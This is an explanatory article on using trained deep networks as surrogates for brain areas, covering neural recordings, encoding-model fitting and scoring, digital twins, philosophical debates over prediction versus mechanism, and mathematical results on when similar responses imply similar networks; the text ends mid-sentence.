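# Deep networks as surrogates for brain areas: what predicting neural responses shows about mechanism, in brains and in AI systems

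## How a trained network comes to stand in for a brain area

A surrogate network is a trained artificial neural network that researchers study in place of another system because it predicts how that system responds. In neuroscience, the other system is usually a brain area. Researchers present the same pictures, films or sounds to the network and to an animal or person, then check whether activity inside the network predicts activity inside the brain. If it does, the network is attractive for experiments because researchers can measure every part of it, run it for as long as they need, and switch any part off and back on.

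It is less clear what researchers can conclude from a good prediction. Neuroscientists mostly want to know the mechanism of a brain area, meaning its parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces behaviour. Accurate prediction doesn't require knowing any of this. Londoners, for example, had usable tide tables centuries before anyone knew why the Moon raises tides. Whether deep networks reveal more about mechanism than those tables did depends a good deal on how researchers build and score the networks.

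### The recordings

Neurons signal with spikes, voltage pulses about a millisecond long. A fine electrode in the tissue picks up the spikes of one neuron or a few neighbours, and researchers usually measure the firing rate at each site after each picture. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) used recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, two areas on the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Monkeys saw 2,560 images for 100 milliseconds each. The data were one number per site per image, the site's average response between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

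Calcium imaging records far more cells but times their activity less precisely. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers use a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium rises, and film the tissue through a microscope. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice this way. Their microscope took six or seven images a second, and software estimated spiking from the changes in brightness.

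Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works on people without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons are active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on predicting fMRI responses. The blood response also lags the stimulus by several seconds, so analysts give the model several time-shifted copies of each stimulus feature and fit a weight to each copy.

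Recordings from electrodes on the human brain are rarer. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes lay a grid of contacts on the surface of the cortex to locate the source of seizures, and some patients agree to listen to stories or look at pictures while the grid is in place. Each contact records the summed voltage of a large population of neurons with millisecond timing, but the grid covers only the areas that the patient's treatment requires.

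The choice of signal limits what any surrogate can show. Even a network that predicted a voxel's response perfectly would not show what each neuron in that voxel did.

### Units, layers and weights

A deep network is a calculation arranged in layers, each with many units. A unit computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and passing it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Networks for images rely on convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image, so that a detector for vertical edges works everywhere. In a recurrent network, some outputs return as inputs at the next time step.

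Training starts from random weights. It measures the network's error on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained network then produces one activation per unit for any picture, and researchers compare these activations with the brain's responses.

### Training on a task first

The older method produces a task-trained surrogate and uses no brain data until late in the process. Kubilius and colleagues trained their network, CORnet-S, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until it named the right category out of a thousand for 73.1% of test pictures. They then froze its weights, ran the images the monkeys had seen through it, and recorded the activations. Finally, they fitted a linear mapping, which finds for each recording site the weighted sum of network units that best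 reproduces that site's responses.

Researchers restrict the mapping to weighted sums because a flexible enough mapping could compute the brain's responses from the raw pixels on its own, and the fit would then not be due to the network. A weighted sum can only select and mix what the network has already computed.

Many studies find the weights by ridge regression. Put the activations in a table *X*, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and the responses of one neuron or voxel in a column *y*. Ridge regression picks the weights *w* that minimise

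$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

and the answer has a closed form,

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term of the quantity to be minimised is the squared prediction error. The second is a charge on large weights, and λ sets the price. The charge matters because units often far outnumber stimuli, in which case infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the fitting data and most of them fail on anything new. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), for example, every stimulus came with roughly 78,000 activations. The analysts tried 15 values of λ between 1 and ten billion, and kept for each voxel the one that best predicted data left out of the fit.

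The score has to come from stimuli that were not used for fitting. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) describes a typical procedure of fitting on 83 sounds, testing on the other 82, and reporting the median over ten different splits. Kubilius and colleagues used partial least squares, a relative of ridge regression that first reduces the activations to a small number of combinations (here 25) that covary with the site's responses. They fitted on 90% of the images and predicted responses to the remaining 10%, repeating this with a different 10% until they had tested on every image. The network's neural predictivity for that area is the median correlation, across sites, between predicted and actual responses. This measure became one component of Brain-Score, their benchmark for ranking networks.

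For most networks, Kubilius and colleagues compared V4 and IT with whichever layer predicted each area best, so a claim that a layer "corresponds to V4" is partly the result of a search. For CORnet-S, however, they assigned its four blocks to four visual areas in advance. The regression also only predicts neural responses from network units, not the reverse. Units with no counterpart in the brain lower the score very little, since the regression can give them weights near zero.

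### Training on the recordings themselves

The newer method is to train a network directly to output neural responses, instead of training it on a task. Neuroscientists call the resulting network a digital twin. A recording session with one animal lasts about an hour, which provides little data for training a large network. Researchers therefore usually split the network into a core that all the neurons share and a small readout for each neuron.

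Wang and colleagues pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Their network has four modules. One works out from eye tracking what part of the screen fell where on the retina. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, because a mouse's visual cortex responds differently when the animal is active or aroused. The core, much the largest, turns the video and the behavioural signals into 512 feature maps. The readout then predicts each neuron's response as

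$$r = \exp(h \cdot w + b),$$

where *h* is the list of 512 feature values at one position in the maps, *w* is that neuron's 512 weights and *b* is a constant. Counting the two coordinates of the position, a neuron has 515 numbers of its own and shares everything else. Earlier designs were less economical. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* traces how a single pair of coordinates replaced a full spatial mask for every neuron.

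All four modules are trained together to predict neural responses. To make a twin of a new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to that animal's recordings. With under 30 minutes of video, the twin was as accurate as networks trained from scratch on more than an hour.

Both kinds of surrogate end in weighted sums of network features, but a good fit means different things in the two cases. Nothing in a task-trained surrogate's training on photographs pushed its features towards those of a monkey's cortex, so its success at predicting neural responses needs explaining. The usual explanation is that object recognition has few good solutions, and evolution and training both arrived near the same one. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford neuroscientist and computer scientist and one of Kubilius's co-authors, gave this account to Weiler in *Building AI simulations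 of the human brain*. A digital twin predicts well because its makers fitted it to brain data. It generally has a better chance of high accuracy, but it includes no hypothesis about why the brain area should respond as it does. Yamins described the change from task training to brain data as a leap from "a theoretical science to an empirical science".

### Reading a score

A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and measured responses is realistic. *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) reports values up to about 0.5 in the visual cortex of people watching a television series. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation arises because the brain responds differently each time the same stimulus is shown. A model that receives only the stimulus makes the same prediction each time, so it cannot predict this variation.

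The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given that variability. Suppose the measured response is a repeatable signal plus noise, and the signal accounts for 64% of the variance, a share called the reliability of the data. A perfect model would output the signal exactly, and its correlation with the noisy measurement would be the square root of the reliability, √0.64 = 0.8, which is the noise ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling corrects a model's raw correlation for noise, so 0.5 becomes 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. In terms of variance, the model explains 0.5² = 25% of the total, which is about 39% (0.625²) of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

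The ceiling depends on the experiment as much as on the brain. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) gives it as

$$CC_{max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}} ,$$

where *N* is the number of times the researchers repeated the stimulus, *NP* the power of the noise and *SP* the power of the signal. With ten repeats, a ceiling of 0.8 corresponds to noise 5.6 times as strong as the signal on any single presentation. Had the researchers played the stimulus only once, the ceiling for the same voxel would have been about 0.39. Raw correlations from two laboratories are thus hard to compare, and a corrected score inherits whatever error there is in the estimate of the ceiling.

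Reported scores also depend on whether the correlation is squared. The study of auditory models squares the corrected correlation before calling it variance explained. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a network that predicts fMRI responses to films, reports a corrected correlation of 0.54 and describes it as 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring it gives about 29%. Either figure would be respectable for whole-brain fMRI, but 29% leaves more than two thirds of the repeatable signal unexplained, and readers need that figure to judge how much room remains for a different mechanism.

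### From prediction to mechanism

"The network predicts the brain area" can introduce claims of very different strength. In rising order of ambition:

1. The network predicts these responses, from these neurons or voxels, to held-out stimuli of the kind used in the fitting.
2. It predicts responses to new kinds of stimuli, such as drifting gratings after a fitting on natural films.
3. It represents the same information as the brain area.
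4. It runs the same algorithm, going through the same steps to get from input to output.
5. Its parts and wiring correspond to those of the circuit.

Only the first claim follows directly from a score on held-out data. The rest need further argument or evidence, and one can be true when another is false. For example, two programs can hold the same list of names in the same alphabetical order but have sorted it by different procedures, so they share the same information but not the same algorithm. A later claim also doesn't always imply the earlier ones, since a model with the right wiring but badly estimated connection strengths might predict poorly.

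Researchers differ on how strong a claim they draw from successful prediction. Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude cautiously that when a model predicts brain responses significantly, some of the information in its features is also represented in the brain. Their tutorial shows why caution is needed. They label short film clips with the categories of the things on screen and predict voxel responses from those labels. The labels predict responses in areas known to respond to categories, but also in early visual cortex, because in films an object's category is correlated with how it looks and moves. That fit alone could have led someone to conclude that early visual cortex represents object categories. Once the model also includes motion features, the labels predict responses only in the category areas. This correction depends on someone having thought of the rival explanation and added it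 to the model.

Kubilius and colleagues go much further, listing "Predictivity, so that it is a mechanistic model of the brain" as their first criterion for CORnet-S and matching its blocks to named cortical areas. They acknowledge that the match is rough because the network has no feedback connections between areas and does not explicitly model the retina or the relay station between retina and cortex. Yamins takes both positions in a single interview. He describes the goal of a digital brain as making "an active copy of those algorithms", imperfect but runnable. Later, when asked whether the computations in networks and brains are similar, he says he shies away from that statement because people disagree about what it would mean.

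### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks trained on ever more brain data will keep improving, as language models did with text, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). These teams include the brain-implant company Neuralink and Meta, which has released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses and draws on data from more than 700 volunteers.

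The Stanford Digital Brain Project best shows the scale of these efforts. On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the project, which aims to build a digital twin of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of imaging. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the imaging will cover roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours each, and that private donors are paying an undisclosed sum. By comparison, the shared core of the mouse twin took about 15 hours of recordings, though those were of individual neurons. Participants will do tasks in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and in a wearable magnetoencephalography helmet. The scanner locates activity to about a millimetre but follows it slowly, while the helmet picks up the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond timing but locates their source poorly. *University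 launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

The project aims to do more than predict neural responses. Yamins, who is part of it, told Chan that one question is where to perturb a diseased brain to move it to a healthy state. In the interview with Weiler, he gave the example of transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression that applies magnetic pulses to part of the brain. Doctors do not yet know exactly how to aim it. A surrogate fitted to responses to films and sounds may be of little help with this, because stimulation can put the brain into states that no film produces, and two surrogates that make the same predictions for every film can make different predictions for a pulse. To be trusted to guide stimulation, a surrogate has to capture something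 closer to the brain's algorithm or wiring.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) refers to reverse engineering the principles of "neural circuit connectivity and function", but the validation it describes tests prediction, using held-out conditions, other groups' datasets and comparison with simpler baselines. Its boldest idea, the super-resolution hypothesis, is that a model forced to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scan records, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. That could work if very few patterns of fine-grained activity are compatible with the coarse measurements. If many are, the model will produce one of them, and its score will not show whether that pattern is the brain's.

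## What a claim about mechanism requires: the conceptual arguments

Philosophers were debating prediction and explanation in neuroscience well before deep networks. One standard case is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. They fitted curves to voltage changes in the squid's giant nerve fibre, and their equations reproduced the spike. But some terms, such as "activation" and "inactivation", did not refer to anything yet found in the cell membrane. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2006 that the model therefore fell short of describing a mechanism. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, point out that all sides accept it as mechanistic once the terms are taken to refer to subunits of ion channels, the pores that let sodium and potassium through. This interpretation links the symbols to parts of the cell without changing the equations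 or their predictions.

In 2011 Craver and David Kaplan made this a general requirement, model-to-mechanism mapping (3M). It requires that the variables in a model correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and that the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the components. Philosophers call a model that gets only the inputs and outputs right a phenomenal model. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), such a model can describe and predict very well without explaining anything.

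The requirement matters in practice because people who understand a mechanism know where to intervene. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of drugs that target a specific receptor. A model with no term for the receptor might predict a healthy cell's behavior perfectly but be no help in predicting what the drug will do.

For surrogate networks, the second half of 3M is harder to meet than the first. A linear mapping from network units to recorded neurons compares patterns of activity, so it shows which units and neurons vary together. Suppose one layer of a network matches V4 and the next matches IT. The second layer depends on the first because a programmer connected them. To find out whether IT depends on V4 in the same way, experimenters have to disturb V4 and observe what happens in IT.

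### How much a mechanistic model can leave out

Read strictly, 3M would disqualify almost every deep network. Their units usually don't spike and aren't divided into excitatory and inhibitory types, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn in anything like the way networks are trained. Cao, a philosopher, and Yamins accept 3M but deny that it requires this much detail.

One argument for using deep networks as models of neurons starts from what experimenters already do. Physiologists average spikes over time windows and repeated trials, and they commonly describe a neuron as something that sums its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. Standard network units come from that description, so if it is wrong, much of experimental neuroscience shares the error. On this view, a modeller may drop a detail when it makes no difference to the capacity under study. For example, a graphics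 chip does not respond to low oxygen as a brain does, but that difference may not matter for recognising an object at a glance.

To keep this from excusing every network, Cao and Yamins add two demands and call the result 3M++. The first is that the model must run, meaning that it produces the behaviour of interest when given new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram with one box per brain area fails because it can't take in pixels and output an object's name. An "ideal observer" also fails, because it is given the object's category instead of computing it from the image. In recordings that Yamins and colleagues published in 2014, networks that worked from pixels predicted IT responses substantially better than ideal observers did. Cao and Yamins take this as a sign that requiring a model to run is a real constraint.

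Their second demand is that a model map onto an animal by the same kind of rule that translates one animal's responses into another's. Neuroscientists already need such a rule because no two monkeys have the same neurons. For V4 and IT, the rule is provisionally a weighted sum. The model then only has to predict a monkey's responses as well as another monkey's responses do.

Several accurate predictors fail these tests. One is a seven-layer network that researchers fitted to a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. It reproduced the cell's output on held-out data, but its layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell. The network and the cell match only if each is treated as a single box with an input and an output, and neither could be run from a description that coarse. Networks that predict how proteins fold fail for much the same reason. An enormous network with a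 single hidden layer would also fail, because it would have nothing that corresponds to the sequence of visual areas, even though it can approximate whatever a deep network computes, by the universal approximation theorem.

The judgment about the single-neuron network poses a problem for digital twins. Wang and colleagues also fitted their mouse model to neural responses, and the model uses one shared core for neurons from six visual areas. A twin could still satisfy 3M++, but someone would have to show that its internal stages correspond to stages in the mouse, which its prediction score doesn't establish.

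Networks trained to recognize objects do better. Cao and Yamins argue that these networks meet the criteria in outline, because their early, middle and late layers best predict responses in early, middle and late visual areas, respectively. The quantitative match is incomplete, with networks explaining about 50% of the variance in IT (a correlation of roughly 0.7). Citing unpublished data, Cao and Yamins put the correlation between two monkeys at about 0.8 and conclude that the networks explain about 87% of the variance they could explain. Their rounded figures give about 77% (0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, which squares to 0.77). They concede that the shortfall is not trivial and that closing it will probably require feedback connections.

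This evidence supports the first half of 3M better than the second. If one layer matches V4 and a later one matches IT on the same images, the network has reproduced the overall change in responses from V4 to IT. But it could have done so through different intermediate steps, and the brain could use routes that the network lacks.

Any such abstraction also holds only under certain conditions. Cao and Yamins give the analogy of a computer chip. Its voltages vary continuously, but the logic of ones and zeros describes it correctly as long as its clock stays below a safe speed. Above that speed, the description can fail. Similarly, a network might be a fair mechanistic model of a brain area while a monkey glances at photographs, but a poor guide to the same tissue under a drug or a magnetic pulse.

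### Prediction and understanding

The dispute so far assumes that to explain is to describe causal structure. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is more concerned with what scientists gain from a model. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), she argues that prediction and understanding trade off, so that the models which predict best tend to provide less understanding. This would be odd if understanding meant having a true picture of the system, since better predictions should then indicate better understanding. She therefore favours a "non-factive" account, on which a model can give understanding without being literally true. On this account, a crude model may aid understanding because it omits detail that may help a network with millions of weights predict well.

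The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a similar worry. Newton's laws can be simplified to explain to a child why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms. Nobody knows whether an equally compact explanation exists for a network fitted to brain data.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that networks are difficult to understand but that there is no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of a nerve fibre is at least one good case for their view. It had only four variables, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recalls, and was both accurate and illuminating. But one case can't rule out a tendency towards such a trade-off, and a single nerve fibre is much simpler than a visual cortex.

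A further reply is that experimenters have full access to a network, unlike a brain. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a mathematical theory of when a simple description captures what a network does, stresses that researchers can measure and change every variable in a deep network exactly. Researchers have begun to use that access to study the brain. Language models trained only on text predict the auditory cortex's responses to speech, which is puzzling because the models were never given sound. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes a team that looked for the reason by locating representations inside such a model and disturbing them.

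This answers the charge that researchers are swapping one black box for another, or at least shows that they can find out how the second one works. But a team could work out every circuit in a surrogate and still need an argument that the brain has those circuits too, as Kaplan and Craver require.

Cao and Yamins also doubt that the brain's workings have a short algorithmic description. If they are right, even complete access to a perfect surrogate would not produce one. They instead try to understand the system through the pressures that shaped it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea mathematically and examines why training on hard tasks should make networks resemble brains.

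### Epicycles and foundation models

Foundation models, large networks first trained on broad data and then adapted to particular uses, have revived these arguments. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss two such models that *Nature* published back to back: Wang and colleagues' mouse model, and Centaur, which predicts people's choices across hundreds of psychology experiments. They warn that prediction alone does not amount to explanation. They argue that even a simulator whose output was indistinguishable from an animal's would meet only a predictive standard.

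Serre and Pavlick's most telling example is Centaur, which beat classical cognitive models at predicting new participants' choices. Critics then found that it sometimes remained accurate without any information about the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices. Participants decide based on the task, so in those cases the model's predictions could not have come from the process participants used. The mouse model is somewhat better evidence about mechanism because its weights partly reflect cell types, the shapes of neurons and their connections, but Serre and Pavlick judge that this still does not show how the circuits compute.

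They also cite a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that it had not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all its data. Because another test of prediction, on a different kind of problem, exposed the failure, the example counts more against narrow tests of prediction than against prediction in general.

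Serre and Pavlick's historical example is Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets well but was false. A new kind of observation eliminated it after centuries of successful predictions. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement did not allow. But the phases were equally compatible with Copernicus's system, which put the Sun at the centre, and with Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth. Harder tests of surrogates can likewise eliminate some wrong mechanisms and still leave more than one candidate.

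Serre and Pavlick see no particular reason to expect that larger models and more data will bring surrogates closer to the brain's mechanisms. Adding data and computing power reliably improves a model's predictions, but brains acquired their circuits through evolution and development, and a network without those constraints may arrive at a different solution. They suggest building such constraints into models and using interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside networks) to extract hypotheses. In language models, for example, adding one pattern of activity turns "good" into "bad", and adding another turns it into "bueno". If human concepts have a similar layout, simple arithmetic on recorded brain activity should recover such relations, which neuroscientists can test. Serre and Pavlick think the exercise is worthwhile even if the brain turns out to work differently. That seems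 fair, since a surrogate used this way only has to suggest an experiment, and the evidence about mechanism comes from the brain.

### Whether the model needs a body

On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter, they discussed whether successfully predicting brain activity brings us closer to explaining the brain, and whether such an explanation also needs a model of the body.

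Brunton's case for the body predates the exchange. Brunton's statement in the report of an August 2025 workshop on NeuroAI, the field that joins neuroscience and AI, is titled "The future of NeuroAI is embodied." In the report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) define an embodied system as one in constant feedback with its surroundings, which senses, acts, and senses the results of its actions. Brains evolved together with bodies and have to cope with the delay between perceiving and moving, which effective systems handle by predicting what comes next. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, also holds that the body inevitably shapes brain function.

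Applied to surrogates, this objection concerns what the models leave out. Wang and colleagues' twin takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, so the body does affect its predictions. But the twin's outputs don't affect its next input, whereas a mouse that turns its head changes the whole image on its retina. If some activity in visual cortex serves to anticipate such changes, the twin may predict that activity from its correlation with running without containing any mechanism that anticipates the changes.

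How much the omission matters depends on what the model is for. The monkeys in Kubilius and colleagues' data saw each picture for a tenth of a second, and an account of that rapid first response can probably leave out limbs, but an account of how a mouse uses vision to cross a room can't. Cao and Yamins's own rule leads to the same conclusion, since it lets a modeller drop only what makes no difference to the capacity in question. The dispute is also unusually testable. Researchers could build two similar models, give only one a simulated body, and see which better predicts neural responses when an experimenter changes the consequences of an animal's movements.

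### What data could settle

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, consider the question in their title ill-posed. Craver is a co-author, so the paper is not an attack on mechanistic explanation. They object that people who answer the question differently are often using "explain" differently. Someone who demands an accurate account of causal structure will count every mismatch between network and brain as a failure, while someone who mainly wants insight can tolerate many. Other philosophers don't require causal detail, and accept an explanation that shows which general constraints a system obeys.

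Neural recordings will not settle which of these standards is right, how much detail a model can omit and still count as mechanistic, or whether an explanation that no human can follow is still an explanation. In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) recommends quietism, which means declining to take a stand on a philosophical question. He is replying to a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI that he thinks gets matters backwards. His advice is often good for the word "mechanism", provided modellers state the level of detail they mean. For example, a network's layers may correspond to visual areas in order even if its units do not correspond to types of cell, and the reverse is also possible.

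Once a modeller has said which features of a network the brain is supposed to share, other people can test the claim. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Sexton and Love replaced a network's own activity with recorded brain activity. If layers and visual areas correspond in order, activity from an early area should support the network's performance when fed into an early layer. But even activity from early areas supported performance only when fed into a high layer. This result is evidence against a specific claim about mechanism, whatever one thinks explanation is.

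Other disputed points also raise open empirical questions. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that nobody had recorded enough neurons, in enough monkeys looking at the same pictures, to know whether a weighted sum is the right rule for translating one animal's neural responses into another's. If monkeys turn out to be more alike than that rule assumes, some networks that now pass will fail. Researchers can partly test Chirimuuta's trade-off by trying to simplify an accurate network and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Testing the causal half of 3M requires intervening on both the brain and the surrogate to see whether matching disturbances have matching effects.

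More data of the usual kind may not settle some of these questions, because different mechanisms can produce the same responses. Determining when that can happen and which assumptions rule it out is partly a mathematical problem.

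## Mathematical results on when similar responses imply similar networks

A circuit with a single unit is enough to show how different mechanisms can produce the same responses. The unit receives an input *x* through a connection of weight *w* and feeds its own output back to itself through a connection of weight *r*. Its activity *y* changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + r\,y + w\,x ,$$

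where τ sets how sluggish the unit is. As long as *r* is below 1, the activity settles where the right-hand side is zero, at

$$y = \frac{w\,x}{1 - r} .$$

With *w* = 1 and *r* = 0, the unit has no feedback and relays its input, so *y* = *x*. With *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, half the settled activity comes from the input and half from the loop, so *y* = *x* as well. Each circuit's settled responses therefore perfectly predict the other's for every input, including inputs unlike any used to fit the prediction.

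Two experiments can distinguish the circuits. The first is to cut the self-connection, which leaves the relay's final value at *x* but lowers the loop's to 0.5*x*. The second is to measure how quickly each circuit settles after an input arrives. The distance to the final value shrinks with a time constant of τ/(1 − *r*), which is τ for the relay and 2τ for the loop. After time τ, the relay has covered 63% of the distance and the loop 39%.

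Any pair of weights with *w* = 1 − *r* gives *y* = *x*, so infinitely many circuits fit the settled responses equally well. Those responses determine only the ratio *w*/(1 − *r*), so *w* and *r* are unidentifiable from such data, and more recordings of the same kind would not help. Timing helps only if the experimenter already knows τ. Otherwise, a relay whose unit is twice as slow would follow exactly the same course as the loop, and only cutting the loop would distinguish them. The monkey recordings that Kubilius and colleagues used have one averaged response per site per image, so they contain neither the timing of responses nor the effects of a cut.

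### What a linear mapping leaves out

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works it out exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The hidden units compute *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the output is *W*₂*h*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel, but each hidden unit now carries a different mixture of signals. In one example task, which was to link items to positions in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activity for the items, once plotted, formed the shape of an elephant.

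The same cancellation happens when researchers map a network to brain responses, because the fitted weights can undo *Q*. If *Q* is a rotation, the ridge regression score does not change. Ridge predictions depend on the activations only through the dot products between rows of the activation table, and a rotation preserves those products. If *Q* stretches some directions more than others, the score can change a little because ridge regression penalizes large weights. A linear mapping therefore can't show which unit carries a signal, how many units carry it, or how the units are connected.

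### Which features drive a regression score

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for a network's neural prediction score by applying a general theory of regression developed by physicists and computer scientists.

The formula breaks the network's activity down into patterns across the stimuli (the eigenvectors of *XXᵀ*, where *X* is the activation table). One pattern might be high for animals and low for everything else. Each pattern *i* has an eigenvalue λ*ᵢ*, which measures how much of the network's activity follows it, and an alignment *Wᵢ*, the share of the brain's response that lies along it. After a fit on *p* stimuli, the expected error, as a share of the total squared response, is

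$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \frac{W_i}{\left(1 + p\lambda_i/\kappa\right)^2} ,$$

where κ and γ are the same for every pattern. Where *p*λ*ᵢ* is nine times κ, the regression removes all but a hundredth of that pattern's contribution, apart from the common factor in front. Where *p*λ*ᵢ* merely equals κ, a quarter remains. A network thus scores well when the patterns that dominate its own activity also account for most of the brain's response. Patterns that are faint in the network contribute only after a fit on many more stimuli, so the ranking of two networks can change with the size of the dataset.

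Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 stages of 32 vision networks. Its predicted errors closely matched the measured ones, with *R*² = 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2, for which they had only 135 images. To learn why training improves predictions of IT, they combined the eigenvalues of a trained network with the alignments of an untrained one, and vice versa. The trained network's alignments gave low error with either set of eigenvalues. Training therefore improved predictions much more by changing which patterns the network expressed than by changing how many dimensions its activity filled.

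Networks can also have the same sum but differ in how their error is distributed. Suppose one network has an error of 0.4 on a single pattern and none elsewhere, while another has an error of 0.025 on each of sixteen patterns. Both errors sum to 0.4. Canatar and colleagues found milder cases of this among real networks. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, hardly changed the total error for V2, V4 or IT, but it concentrated that error in fewer patterns. They found less variation among networks with equal scores than they had expected, so the networks in use may be more alike than the formula requires.

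The formula has no term for a unit or a connection, and it assumes that the brain's response is a fixed, noiseless function of the stimulus. Within those limits, a good score depends on information that the network and brain share, and that information must be prominent in the network. The formula does not show how either one computes it.

### Weak and strong alignment

Networks with the same responses could therefore differ internally, but Cao and Yamins have argued that on demanding tasks they mostly won't. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike those networks have to be. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University formalize the principle as theorems.

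In the theorems, *z* stands for a unit's weighted sum, and the nonlinear function is for most purposes ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Yamins and Nayebi define two ways in which a layer of network A can correspond to a layer of network B:

- **Weak alignment:** the layers are equal up to an affine map, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. For every input, *z*ᴮ = *Tz*ᴬ + *a*, and the map loses no information.
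- **Strong alignment:** each unit in A has its own partner in B, whose activity is the same up to a scale factor.

Linear mappings test for approximate weak alignment. A network and its scrambled copy are weakly aligned but usually not strongly aligned.

The first theorem assumes exact weak alignment at two successive layers. It follows that every unit the task *uses* in the earlier layer has a partner in the other network. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs push its sum both above and below zero, and if the next layer reads its output. Now let *m* be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could do the task to the required accuracy, and let *d* be the width of the layer. Then

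$$\text{share of matched units} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d} .$$

If the task forces a layer to use 60 units, at least 60% of the units match in a layer of 100, but the guarantee falls to 6% in a layer of 1,000. These minimums follow from the difficulty of the task alone, and the actual match could be higher. If the network used 900 units in a layer of 1,000 for the task, those 900 would match, provided the other network really were weakly aligned with it at both layers.

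### Why a nonlinearity exposes misaligned units

The proof relies on the bend at zero in a ReLU unit's response. Suppose two units in network A have sums *a* and *b*, and two units in network B have sums *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Before the nonlinearity, the layers are weakly aligned because either pair can be computed from the other. If *b* stays at 1 while *a* rises from −2 to 2, the output of A's first unit is flat until *a* reaches 0 and then climbs, while B's units bend at *a* = −1 and *a* = 1. An affine map can't create or move a bend, so no weighted sum of B's outputs bends at 0. If A's next layer uses the first unit's output, the two networks can't be weakly aligned at that layer. Weak alignment on both sides of the nonlinearity therefore requires the bends to coincide, which requires the units to match.

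Real networks are never exactly aligned, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which the guaranteed share falls as the errors of the two affine maps grow. The rate depends on a constant that they prove is positive but do not calculate. The best task-trained networks leave about half the variance in IT unexplained, and nobody yet knows whether the theorem guarantees anything for errors that large.

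### Carrying alignment upstream

A second group of theorems starts from weak alignment at the last layer compared and works backwards. Each sum in that layer has the form

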